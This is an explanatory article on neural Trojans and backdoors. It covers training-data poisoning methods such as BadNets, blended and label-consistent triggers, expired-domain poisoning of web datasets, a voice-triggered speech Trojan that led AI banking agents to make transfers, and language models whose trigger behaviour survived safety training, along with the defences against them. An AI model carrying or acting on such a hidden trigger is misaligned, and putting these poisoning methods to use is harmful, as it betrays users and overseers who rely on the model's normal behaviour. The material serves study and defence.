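# Neural Trojans, and how they differ from backdoors, data poisoning, evasion and model inversion

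## How models are trained and used, and where an attacker can interfere

A neural Trojan is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine learning model. The model works normally until a particular signal, the trigger, appears in its input. The subject belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how models learn from data. Writers in the field often use related terms loosely, but "backdoor" is usually a synonym for Trojan. Data poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from. Evasion means altering an input so that an unaltered model gets it wrong, and model inversion means working back from a model to its training data. These attacks happen at different stages of building and using a model.

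### Training and use

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog". Its output also depends on a list of numbers θ, called parameters or weights. A neural network is one such function, and a large one has billions of parameters. To set them, the developer gathers a training set D of pairs (x, y), where the label y is the class that a person or an automatic process has assigned to x. An algorithm then adjusts θ until the outputs of f match the labels well.

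To do this the algorithm needs a measure of error, the loss L. The loss is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability and small when it gives it a high one. The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a change of θ would raise the loss fastest, and moves θ a short way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(f(x), y)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step length. In practice, developers average the gradient over a small batch of examples and repeat the step many thousands of times.

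A toy model with a single parameter θ can illustrate one training step. It gives "cat" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where x is one number measured from the picture. With θ = 0 and x = 2, that probability is 0.5. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. If the label is "cat", the gradient is −1, so with η = 0.1, θ moves to 0.1 and the probability of "cat" rises to 0.55. If someone has changed the label to "dog", the gradient is +1, θ moves to −0.1, and the probability of "cat" falls to 0.45. The update rule does not check whether the label is correct. Training fits the model to whatever the training set contains, and every attack through data relies on this.

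When the loss stops falling, the developer freezes θ, tests the model on examples held back from training, and deploys it. The model then assigns a class to each new, unlabeled input, usually with no further change to θ.

A language model fits the same description. Its input x is the text so far, its classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary, and the label y is the token that came next. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) treats language modelling as a sequence of classification problems. The labels come from the text itself, so nobody has to annotate it, and developers can train on as much text as they can collect. To generate text, the model picks a token, appends it and predicts the next one. Developers then usually train the model further (fine-tune it) on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as example answers written by people. The last stage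 often uses reinforcement learning, which trains the model to raise a reward score rather than match a label, so the description above fits it only loosely.

### Where an attacker can interfere

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It lists six capabilities that an attacker on a predictive model, such as a classifier, might have. These capabilities apply at different stages of the model's life cycle.

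At data collection, the attacker may have *training data control*, the power to insert examples into D or modify existing ones. This power doesn't necessarily include choosing the labels. NIST's list of capabilities covers that separately under *label limit*, which is a restriction on the attacker. For example, an attacker under a label limit can alter a photograph of a cat but can't choose its label.

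An attacker can interfere with training in two further ways. With *source code control*, the attacker changes the training program or something it depends on, such as a random number generator or an open-source library. With *model control*, the attacker changes θ itself. This can happen mid-training in federated learning, for example, where many participants each compute an update to the model on their own data and send it to a central server that combines the updates. A dishonest participant can send any update it likes. Model control also covers the case where a customer pays another firm to train a model on the customer's dataset.

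The finished model then reaches its users, often as a file on a public website. Whoever supplies the file can alter θ, or the code packaged with it, before anyone downloads it. NIST uses only two stages, training and deployment, and counts tampering by a supplier under training. Treating supply as a separate stage is useful to people who download models, because the file can be altered even when their own training data and code are clean.

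Once the model is deployed, an attacker with *testing data control* can alter the inputs it receives. ("Testing data" here includes live inputs as well as the developer's test set.) Finally, an attacker with *query access* can submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be only a class or may also include the probabilities. Any customer of a paid prediction service has this access.

For generative models, which produce text or images, Vassilev and colleagues give a shorter list. It still includes control of training data, control of the model and query access, and it adds *resource control*, the power to change documents or web pages that the model reads while it works. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so text on a web page can act as an instruction.

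### Why outsiders can reach the training process

Most models rely on data, code or training from outside the organisation that builds them, so an attacker may be able to interfere without breaking in or bribing someone.

The first reason is that data collections for large models contain billions of items from the web, far too many for anyone to inspect, and the people who compile them often do not distribute the items themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that storage costs, privacy and copyright lead many compilers to publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each image. Each user then downloads the images, possibly years later, when some of the domain names have expired. Anyone can buy an expired domain and serve different images from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2023, $60 would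 have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.02% of the images in each of the ten datasets they examined, and 0.79% in the most exposed. The buyer controls the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the published list, so this is also a real instance of NIST's label limit.

Other collections consist of periodic snapshots. Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can time a false edit to land just before the visit. The edit then stays in the snapshot even after an editor removes it from the site. Carlini and colleagues knew of no actual attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote. They informed the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six now publish cryptographic hashes,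 short fingerprints that let a downloader confirm that a file has not changed since the compiler first saw it. This check also rejects images that a site has merely resized or re-encoded, and it does not protect against material that was bad from the start.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) observe in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that, besides using web pages, developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and an attacker could become one of them. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route much less.

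The second reason is that developers reuse one another's models. Training a large network from scratch is expensive, so developers commonly download one and adapt it. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, describes a common form of this. The downloaded network has two parts: a feature extractor φ, which turns an image into a list of useful measurements, and a final layer, which turns the measurements into a class. The developer retrains only the final layer, so an outsider has done most of the training and the developer's clean data never changes φ. If a customer outsources all the training, the outsider supplies both parts. The customer can still check accuracy on examples kept back for testing, but that check covers only the kinds of input among those examples.

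Hugging Face, the dominant site for sharing models, hosted more than 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had publicly flagged. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one open-source project, and more than 5,000 code repositories that referred to a flagged model. Developers had also fine-tuned flagged models to make 419 new ones. One small model that classifies the sentiment of a text had more than 655,000 downloads, and other people had built 24 models on it. Nguyen and colleagues found no sign, in the recurring code patterns they examined, that developers verified where a model had come from.

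These figures show how widely an untrusted model can spread, but they do not count Trojans. The scanner flags hidden changes to a network's structure, and it also flags files that can run malicious code as soon as someone opens them, which is an ordinary software attack delivered in a model file. The scanner flagged the sentiment model for the second reason.

Attackers can also interfere at points other than the data and model files. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) adapt a standard map of attacks on open-source software. The attacks range from an unauthorised change to the source code, through a compromised library or training process, to a takeover of the site that hosts the finished product. In their view, researchers have studied poisoned training data extensively and the other attacks much less, although attackers have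 already used some of them.

### What the attacker wants and knows

Security engineers sort attacks by the property they violate, and Vassilev and colleagues use the three traditional properties. An *integrity* violation makes the model produce outputs that serve the attacker's purpose instead of the model's intended one. An *availability* breakdown denies other people timely and reliable use of the model. A *privacy* compromise leaks restricted information about the training data or the model itself. With a spam filter, the attacker might get one sender's messages through (integrity), make the filter block so much legitimate mail that its owner switches it off (availability), or recover sentences from the private emails it was trained on (privacy). For generative models, NIST adds a fourth goal, *misuse*, in which the attacker bypasses the owner's restrictions on the model's outputs.

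The boundaries are less firm than the list suggests. Cinà and colleagues call an attack an integrity violation only if it evades detection and leaves normal operation intact. Suppose someone poisons a spam filter so that it blocks every message from one company. This is an integrity violation in NIST's sense, because the filter produces the output the attacker wanted. It could also be called an availability violation on the survey's wording, since the company is a legitimate user that has lost the service.

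An attacker who cannot change a model's parameters may still be able to read them, so researchers also classify attacks by what the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the training data, the structure of the network and the settings used in training. This is often unrealistic, and researchers assume it mainly to test a defence against the worst case. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries. NIST calls everything in between *gray-box*. By this definition, someone who downloads a public model and can read every parameter, but has never seen the training data, is a gray-box attacker.

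The meaning of "black-box" also varies. Cinà and colleagues use it for an attacker who collects similar data, trains a substitute model, works out the attack on the substitute and then tries it on the real target. NIST would class that attacker as gray-box, because the attacker has partial knowledge of the data or the model. So a "black-box" attack in one paper may require more knowledge than one in another, which affects how to read claims about practical attacks.

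### Three measures

*Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary, trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. If it gets 9,400 of 10,000 test images right, its clean accuracy is 94%. One can judge an attack's effect on clean accuracy only by comparing this figure with the accuracy of a model trained in the same way without interference. If that model scores 94.3%, the attack has lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, which a user would be unlikely to notice.

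*Attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs that produce the output the attacker chose. If the attacker adds a trigger to 900 images and the model assigns 882 of them to the attacker's target class, the rate is 98%. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) counts only images whose true class is not the target. This rule is sensible because, with ten equally common classes, a perfect and unattacked model would otherwise score 10% by correctly classifying images of the target class.

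Even with that rule, an attack's success rate should be compared with the rate for clean models, which can be above zero. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports that models trained on entirely clean labels classified triggered pictures of trucks as deer 0.1% of the time, but triggered pictures of dogs as cats 6.1% of the time, because dogs and cats look alike. A success rate of 7% would therefore be strong evidence of an attack for trucks and deer, but almost none for dogs and cats.

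The same two measures apply to language models once researchers define what counts as success. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Attack success rate was the share of triggered texts in which the model switched, and clean accuracy was the share of trigger-free texts in which it did not. Clean accuracy did not measure the quality of the English.

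*Poisoning rate* is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. If D is the clean data and Dₚ the attacker's examples, the victim trains on both, and the rate is the size of Dₚ divided by the combined size of D and Dₚ. For example, 500 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000 give a rate of 1%. A low rate suggests an attack that takes little effort and is hard to spot, but the percentage can mislead for very large training sets. Souly and colleagues put 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens, into the training data of language models of several sizes. These documents made up 0.0035% of the data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than twentyfold difference, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. In their experiments, the attack did not succeed with 100 documents.

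## What a neural Trojan is, and whether it differs from a backdoor

An attacker needs a Trojaned model to have both high clean accuracy, so that people will use it, and a high attack success rate, so that the trigger is useful. The formal definition of a Trojan combines these two requirements in a single objective.

### The definition

Let T be an operation that adds the trigger to an input, such as pasting a small yellow square onto a photograph. Let τ(y) be the output that the attacker wants for a triggered input whose correct label is y. The attacker looks for parameters θ that make this sum as small as possible:

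E[L(f(x), y)] + λ E[L(f(T(x)), τ(y))]

E is the average over ordinary examples (x, y), L is the loss, and λ is a positive number that sets the weight of the second part. The first part is small when the model handles ordinary inputs correctly, and the second is small when triggered inputs produce the attacker's output. Minimising only the first part gives an ordinary model with no Trojan. A model that minimises only the second might answer "deer" to every picture. Its attack success rate would be 100%, but with ten equally common classes its clean accuracy would be 10%.

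*Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), adds a third part to this objective, the "perceivable risk", which is the chance that a person or a program will recognise a triggered example as malicious. Some attacks give this risk no weight, so a Trojan can have a conspicuous trigger. The function τ allows for different aims. In an "all-to-one" attack, every triggered input should receive the same label. In an "all-to-all" attack, the target label depends on the correct one. For example, the model might classify each digit as the next one up.

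An attacker who controls only the training data cannot choose θ directly, but the victim's own training can produce the θ the attacker wants. Suppose the victim trains on m clean examples and n triggered ones that carry the attacker's labels. Minimising the average loss over all m + n examples is equivalent to minimising the average loss over the clean examples plus n/m times the average loss over the triggered ones. This is the attacker's objective with λ = n/m, the value Li and colleagues give for BadNets, an influential early attack. With 500 triggered examples and 49,500 clean ones, λ is only about 0.01. Such a small weight can be enough because the two parts of the objective barely conflict. Ordinary inputs do not contain the trigger, so a network with spare capacity can fit both.

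The objective does not depend on how the parameters got their values. A poisoned dataset, a dishonest training service and an edited model file can all produce a model that satisfies it.

A Trojan does not always require somebody to alter an input, although the notation T(x) suggests that it does. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech-recognition models so that the natural voice of one person, the actor Judi Dench, acted as the trigger. For a Trojan like this, the second average has to run over a set of trigger inputs, here recordings of her voice, instead of altered versions of ordinary inputs. With two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of cloned speech, the researchers made OpenAI's Whisper-medium transcribe 90.2% of unseen clips of her as "I am hacked". The model gave the same transcription for 1.7% of clips of other speakers.

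However, Whisper-medium did less well on the first part of the objective, as its word error rate on one benchmark of ordinary speech rose from 6.69% to 13.24%. Nvidia's Parakeet did better, with a success rate of 97.0% and a rise in word error rate from 9.2% to 10.29% on the same benchmark. The definition sets no limit on how much accuracy a model may lose, so whether a Trojaned model "works normally" is a matter of degree.

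### Trigger, payload and rarity

The payload is what the model does once the trigger appears. In *PoTrojan* (2018), the trigger and payload correspond to separate connections in a network. The example is a small network that converts four-bit binary numbers to decimal. The attacker adds one neuron. Its four incoming connections each have a weight of 1, so it receives the number of 1s in the input, and its outgoing connection, the "payload synapse", has a weight of −1. Suppose this neuron outputs 1 when all four bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network then converts 1111 to 14 instead of 15 and converts the other fifteen inputs correctly.

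A payload can be much more harmful than a wrong number if other systems act on the output. In another experiment, Krčo and colleagues trained the speech model to add a sentence to the target's transcript requesting a $5,000 bank transfer. They passed the transcripts to AI agents in a simulated banking environment, and the agents made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases.

Vassilev and colleagues write in NIST's glossary that a Trojan's trigger must be rare in the normal operating environment, because otherwise it would reduce the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. If the trigger appears by chance in one ordinary input in 1,000, a customer who tests the model on 10,000 inputs can expect to see it about ten times. If it appears in one input in a million, the chance of seeing it at all in those 10,000 tests is about 1%.

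Whether testing reveals a Trojan depends on how often the trigger appears in the tests, which may differ from how often it appears in use. For the voice Trojan, almost no tester would happen to use a recording of the target, but the target would set it off nearly every time she spoke.

### The comparison with hardware Trojans

*Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) compares neural Trojans with hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip that make it malfunction under certain conditions. Both kinds leave the product working correctly for the vast majority of inputs, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose them. In the rare cases where they activate, the product behaves very differently from normal.

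The comparison fails in two ways. First, a single wrong result from a chip is evidence of a fault, whereas people expect a neural network to make occasional mistakes. A classifier that is 98% accurate gets 200 of every 10,000 inputs wrong, and a few more errors caused by a trigger would not stand out. Second, engineers can check a suspect chip against a trusted reference copy, called a "golden" chip. Liu and colleagues point out that the buyer of a neural network has no such copy. Even a buyer who has the training data cannot design the whole network, which is why the buyer went to a vendor.

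A clean network trained for the same task might not help much in detecting a Trojan. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojAI, a programme on detecting Trojans run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its test teams produced 19,264 models, about half of them with Trojans. When they trained models from scratch with different random starting values, the weights came out significantly different, so a difference in weights between two such models is not evidence of tampering. When they planted Trojans by fine-tuning existing models, the weights changed only a little, which in some ways made detection easier. A buyer who has the original of a fine-tuned model therefore has something like a golden chip, provided that the original is clean.

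### Where the term comes from

Both words come from ordinary computer security. A Trojan horse is a program that looks useful but hides a malicious function, and a backdoor is a hidden way past a system's access controls.

Krčo and colleagues credit Arturo Geigel with the first hidden Trojan in a neural network, in work published in 2013. Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, describe how it works. The attacker stores a payload in the network's weights. When the network receives the trigger, a particular sequence of inputs, it outputs the payload in encoded form. This output is only a list of numbers, so the network can do harm only as part of a program that decodes the numbers into attack code and runs it. Geigel tested the attack with synthetic payloads and with an existing piece of executable code.

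This is close to conventional malware hidden in a neural network, and it requires the attacker to control most of the environment. In a later doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised Learning Trojan*, Geigel addresses the harder case of an attacker without that control, and presents this as the main difference from the earlier Trojan.

Vassilev and colleagues, by contrast, call BadNets (2017) the first backdoor poisoning attack. The BadNets attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels. The payload is a wrong answer, which no special program has to decode. The two claims are compatible because Geigel hid code in a network, while BadNets planted a misclassification through training data. The formal objective covers both, since τ can be a string of numbers that encodes a program. Li and colleagues claim more broadly that BadNets was the first backdoor attack in deep learning.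 That is compatible with Geigel's 2013 work only if "deep learning" excludes the simpler networks in that work or "backdoor" excludes hidden code.

Liu and colleagues also published in 2017 and seem to have worked independently, as they cite neither Geigel nor BadNets. They took the idea from watermarking, where the trainer teaches a network secret input-output pairs that can later prove who made it. The formal definition of a Trojan doesn't exclude watermarked networks, because they too are trained to perform well on ordinary inputs and give unusual, pre-arranged outputs on secret ones. The two differ only in the trainer's purpose, which a loss formula can't express.

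### Liu, Xie and Srivastava's experiment

Liu and colleagues define a neural Trojan as malicious hidden functionality that a vendor builds into a network. In their example, a company buys a face-recognition network to control access to a system, but the vendor has trained the network to accept a spy's face as that of an authorised person. The company tests the network only on pictures of authorised people, so it doesn't find the problem.

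They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a small network with 784 inputs, 300 hidden neurons and ten outputs. The trigger was the digit "4" printed in a computer font. Acting as the vendor, they trained the network on 60,000 ordinary MNIST images and 864 images of printed 4s, about 1.4% of the total. They made ten Trojaned networks, each with a different digit as the target label for the printed 4s, and one clean network for comparison.

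They then tested the networks on 10,000 new handwritten digits and 152 new printed 4s. On average, the Trojaned networks gave the attacker's label to 99.2% of the printed 4s. Their clean accuracy averaged 97.77%, against 97.97% for the clean network. Because there was only one clean network to compare against, this gap of 0.2 percentage points may just be normal variation between training runs.

One of the ten target labels was "4", the correct answer for a printed 4, so for that network a correct classification counted as a successful attack. This makes little difference to the main result, because the other nine networks must still have averaged at least 99.1%, but it matters more for the defences.

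Liu and colleagues tried three of these defences. The first screens inputs before they reach the network. The buyer does not know what the trigger looks like, so they train ten simple classifiers on ordinary data, one to recognise each digit, and reject any input that none of them accepts. The second continues training the purchased network on ordinary data. This training minimises only the first part of the formal objective and no longer keeps the second part low. The third puts an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, in front of the purchased network. Liu and colleagues trained theirs only on handwritten digits, so it reproduced those well but distorted the printed ones, often so much that they no longer worked as triggers.

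| Defence | What the buyer needs | Triggers stopped | Cost on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input screening (decision trees) | Labelled ordinary data | 99.8% | Rejects 12.2% of them |
| Re-training on 12,000 images | Labelled ordinary data and a network whose weights it can change | 94.1% | Accuracy falls by about 2 points |
| Autoencoder | Unlabelled ordinary data | 90.2% | Accuracy falls by 2.36 points (1.00 for the clean network) |

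Input screening stops the most triggers, but if one input in 1,000 contains a trigger, the buyer rejects about 122 legitimate inputs for every trigger caught. A version that used support vector machines, another simple kind of classifier, did worse on both counts, catching 72.6% of triggers and rejecting 13.4% of legitimate inputs. Re-training lowered the clean network's accuracy too, by about 2 points, so a buyer who re-trains as a precaution loses accuracy even if there was no Trojan. Liu and colleagues suggest that the 12,000 re-training images, a fifth of the original number, may not have represented the full range of handwriting well.

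The figures for re-training and the autoencoder may understate how well these defences worked. Even after a perfect defence, the network whose target label was "4" would correctly label a printed 4 as "4", and the experiment would count this as an activated Trojan. If one network in ten did this every time, it would add 10 percentage points to the average activation rate. That average was 5.9% after re-training and 9.8% with the autoencoder, so correct answers could account for much of it.

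A more serious limitation is that screening and the autoencoder both depend on the trigger looking unlike ordinary data. Liu and colleagues make this part of their account of Trojans, arguing that a trigger drawn from ordinary data would show up in testing and lower accuracy. But a triggered input can be very close to an ordinary one. Li and colleagues describe a successful attack whose trigger was faint random noise, and there is no reason to expect a screen that catches printed digits to catch such noise.

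Re-training does not have this weakness, and Krčo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean speech removed their voice Trojan. But re-training does not always work. Reese and colleagues describe language models whose hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, and they regard completely removing a Trojan without damaging the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem.

### Is a Trojan the same thing as a backdoor?

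Most of these writers use "Trojan" and "backdoor" for the same thing. Li and colleagues say in a footnote that a backdoor is also called a "neural trojan" or "trojan", and that they chose "backdoor" because it is the most common term. Jin and colleagues use both words for one attack, and call the cases that involve poisoned data "data-driven Trojans", which implies that other kinds exist.

Reese and colleagues define a Trojan as a backdoor in a neural network that makes it behave in a specific way when it receives a specific trigger. They group backdoor attacks by whether the attacker changes the network's training data, weights or structure. They add that their definition is hard to use for detection, because a network that consistently misclassifies one kind of input may have a Trojan or may just be badly trained. These false alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, and the test teams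 tried to reduce them by making their models as accurate as possible. The report also uses "natural Trojans" for weaknesses that nobody planted, although its summary describes Trojans as intentional.

Other writers distinguish the two terms, but not all in the same way. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) uses "Trojan attack" for the act and "backdoor" for what it leaves in the model, though not strictly. It also refers to inserting a Trojan into a model and calls an image with a trigger a "Trojaned sample". Liu and colleagues reserve "neural Trojan" for functionality that a malicious vendor builds in, yet they call the spy's way past the face-recognition system a "back door". In Geigel's 2013 work, the Trojan delivers hidden code, which most later Trojans do not.

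Another possible distinction is that a "Trojan" is a model somebody has tampered with, while a "backdoor" is the result of a poisoned dataset. None of these writers states this rule outright, but Vassilev and colleagues come closest in NIST's glossary. They define a Trojan as a malicious, hard-to-detect modification to a model that changes the system's function "upon a signal from an attacker". They define a backdoor poisoning attack as a poisoning attack that makes a model respond to a particular "backdoor pattern". Together, the two entries seem to assign Trojans to models and backdoors to data.

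But the entry for "trojan" also allows the word to be used interchangeably with "backdoor pattern", which the glossary defines as a transformation or insertion applied to a data sample, in other words the trigger. "Trojan" can therefore mean either the change to the model or the trigger that activates it. The main text does not keep the route distinction either. Vassilev and colleagues treat "backdoored" and "Trojaned" as equivalent when they describe a method for detecting such models, and they include backdoor attacks in which the attacker changes the training code or the structure of the network. The reference to an attacker's signal also fits the voice Trojan poorly, because there the victim unknowingly supplies the signal.

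Distinguishing the two terms by route has a deeper problem, which is that the same attack can fit both. In the MNIST experiment, the vendor added 864 images to the training data and then delivered a tampered network, so the result would be a backdoor because of the data and a Trojan because of the network. The same is true of any successful attack through data, since it works only by changing the parameters the victim ends up with. A buyer who receives only the finished file may be unable to tell which term applies.

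The route still matters for defence. Li and colleagues compare users' options in different situations. Someone who trains on an outside dataset can inspect and clean the data and controls every later step. Someone who downloads a finished model can alter it or filter its inputs but cannot go back to the data, and a customer who reaches the model only through a paid service cannot alter it. It is clearer to state the route directly, as in "a Trojan planted through training data", than to imply it through the choice of noun.

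From here on, "neural Trojan" therefore means any trigger-activated behaviour hidden in a model, however the attacker put it there. "Trigger" means the feature of the input or its context that activates the behaviour, not the change in the model. "Backdoor" appears where a source uses it and means the same as "neural Trojan" unless the text gives a narrower meaning. "Backdoor" is more common in research, but NIST also uses it in its terms for a pattern in the data and for a kind of poisoning, so "Trojan" is easier to reserve for the behaviour in the model. A literature search needs both words, because searching for one will miss much of the work that uses the other.

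## Trojans planted through training data

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) sets out the basic method for planting a Trojan through training data. Later attacks mostly keep its structure but require less of the attacker.

### The BadNets recipe

The attacker picks some training images at random, copies them and stamps a small pattern on each copy. The attacker then gives the copies the label the Trojan should produce and adds them to the training set. Training runs as usual. Once the model is in use, anyone who gives it an input with the pattern gets the attacker's label.

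Gu and colleagues first tried this on the handwritten digits of MNIST. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where the original images are always dark. They ran the attack 90 times, once for every pairing of a true digit with a wrong target digit. Each time, the network gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of triggered images, and its error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an unattacked network.

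Their better-known experiment used a system that finds and classifies road signs in photographs taken from a car. The dataset had 8,612 US images and three classes of sign, which were stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The aim was to make the system classify stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs.

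| Network | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 90.0% | 88.3% | n/a |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell by less than 1%, which is correct for the square and flower triggers but not for the bomb. In the network trained with the bomb trigger, the average also hides a 12-point drop in accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, perhaps because the poisoned stop signs distorted what the model learned about that class. A buyer who looked only at average accuracy might accept any of these networks, but checking each class would give them reason to question the one trained with the bomb.

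They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This is only one photograph, but it shows that a physical object can act as the trigger, as well as a digital edit to an image.

In a second version of the attack, the sticker was meant to make the network choose any wrong class. Accuracy on signs with the yellow square fell to 1.3%. The unattacked network scored 82.0% on signs with the same sticker, so covering part of the sign accounts for only about 8 points of the loss.

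The BadNets attacker has more control than the attack requires. Gu and colleagues imagined a dishonest firm that trains the model for a customer, and in some of the MNIST runs they had to adjust the training settings before the attack would work. They reported success when 10% of the MNIST training set was triggered images, but did not look for the smallest share that would work. Two years later, in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated the attack with a standard network and standard training on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They needed only about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the set.

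### Why ordinary training learns the trigger

A toy classifier shows why so few examples can do so much. Let x be a number measured from the picture, as before, and let t be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. The classifier gives the target class the probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θx + vt)))

where θ and v are the two weights that training sets. If an example carries the target label, the gradient of the loss with respect to v is (p − 1)t. If it carries any other label, the gradient is pt. On a clean example t is 0, so both expressions are zero and v stays where it is, however many clean examples the model sees. On a triggered example the label is always the target, so the gradient is negative and the update raises v. After enough of these updates, v is large enough to outweigh θx, and the trigger produces the target class whatever else is in the picture.

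Clean accuracy barely changes because the term vt is zero whenever the trigger is absent. The poisoned examples do some damage to θ, since a truck labelled "deer" pushes it in the wrong direction, but clean examples push it back, and there are far more of them. The poisoned examples also do less further damage as v grows, because p approaches 1 on them and their gradient shrinks towards zero.

A real network has no ready-made input t, so training has to build a trigger detector from the network's ordinary weights. Gu and colleagues compare this with attaching a second network that detects only the trigger and overrides the first network's output when the trigger is present. Their attacker cannot add parts to the customer's design, so a single network has to both classify images and detect the trigger. In the MNIST networks, they found filters in the first layer that seemed dedicated to the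 trigger. In the road-sign networks, they found no such filters in the first layer, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the final stage of image processing before classification) became active only when the sticker was present.

### Fainter triggers and correct labels

Anyone who browses the BadNets training data may notice a stop sign with a yellow square on it, labeled "speed limit". An attacker can make such images harder to notice by hiding the pattern or keeping the labels correct.

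Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, hid the pattern. Their attacker knows nothing about the victim's model or its training data and can only slip in a few extra samples, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team might. Instead of pasting a patch, the attacker blends a whole image k, such as random noise, into a photograph x:

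αk + (1 − α)x

With α = 0.2, each pixel is one-fifth noise and four-fifths photograph, and Chen and colleagues found the noise hard to notice. The attacker can use a low α in the poisoned training images, which somebody might inspect, and a higher α later to fool the trained model.

They tested this on face recognition, with about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. The attacker added 115 blended faces, all labelled as one target person. With α at 0.2 in training and 0.5 in use, the model identified 97.43% of triggered faces as the target with more than 85% confidence. Its accuracy on clean images was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for an unpoisoned model.

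Success depended heavily on how visible the noise was at the time of use. When α was 0.2, as in the training data, the success rate fell to 53.74%, and at 0.1 it fell to 1.83%. So the trigger was inconspicuous in the training data but much more noticeable when it worked reliably. The 115 poisoned images were also only about 0.02% of the dataset, but the average person in it had fewer than 500 images. The poisoned faces would therefore make up about a fifth of an average person's images, making them much easier to spot for an inspector who happened to check that person.

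Chen and colleagues also used glasses as triggers, which an attacker can wear. For two of five volunteers, wearing a real pair of sunglasses triggered the attack in every test photograph with 40 poisoned images in the training data, 20 of them real photographs of the other volunteers wearing the glasses. For the other three, the attack failed in some test photographs even with 200 poisoned images.

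Blending leaves the poisoned images with wrong labels, which are easy to look for. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images using the BadNets method, then trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the whole set by loss. The roughly 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, which were visibly mislabelled. Finding one such image might well prompt a search for the rest.

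Putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class keeps every label correct, but the attack then works poorly. Even when Turner and colleagues put the trigger on 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. A model learns little about the trigger from images it can already classify. Suppose the toy classifier already gives a picture of a deer a 0.99 probability of being a deer. Adding the trigger and keeping the label "deer" produces a gradient of −0.01 for v. Adding it to a truck labelled "deer", which the classifier gives a 0.01 probability of being a deer, produces a gradient of −0.99, about a hundred times as large.

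Turner and colleagues therefore made the pictures harder to classify before adding the trigger. One method used a generative model to shift the image slightly towards another class. A more effective one applied an adversarial perturbation, a small change calculated to raise the loss of a separately trained model. Evasion attacks apply the same technique to the inputs of a finished model. A person still sees a bird labelled "bird", but the bird is harder for the network to recognise, so it learns to rely on the trigger instead. With 75 such images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the target classes. When the researchers removed the trigger from the poisoned images, the model's loss on them stayed high throughout training, which showed that it had learned the trigger instead of the bird.

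They also tested the extreme case of poisoning all 5,000 images of the target class. The network then recognized that class only by the trigger and misclassified every clean image of it. An attacker therefore has to leave enough clean examples for the model to also learn the real class.

An attacker can hide the trigger and keep the labels correct, but must poison more images. Turner and colleagues made the corner pattern faint. They also repeated it in all four corners, because victims often crop and flip training images at random, which can make a single corner mark disappear. This attack needed at least 300 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training set. The attacker can again use a stronger trigger later. Wherever the faint pattern succeeded more than 20% of the time, the fully visible one almost always succeeded.

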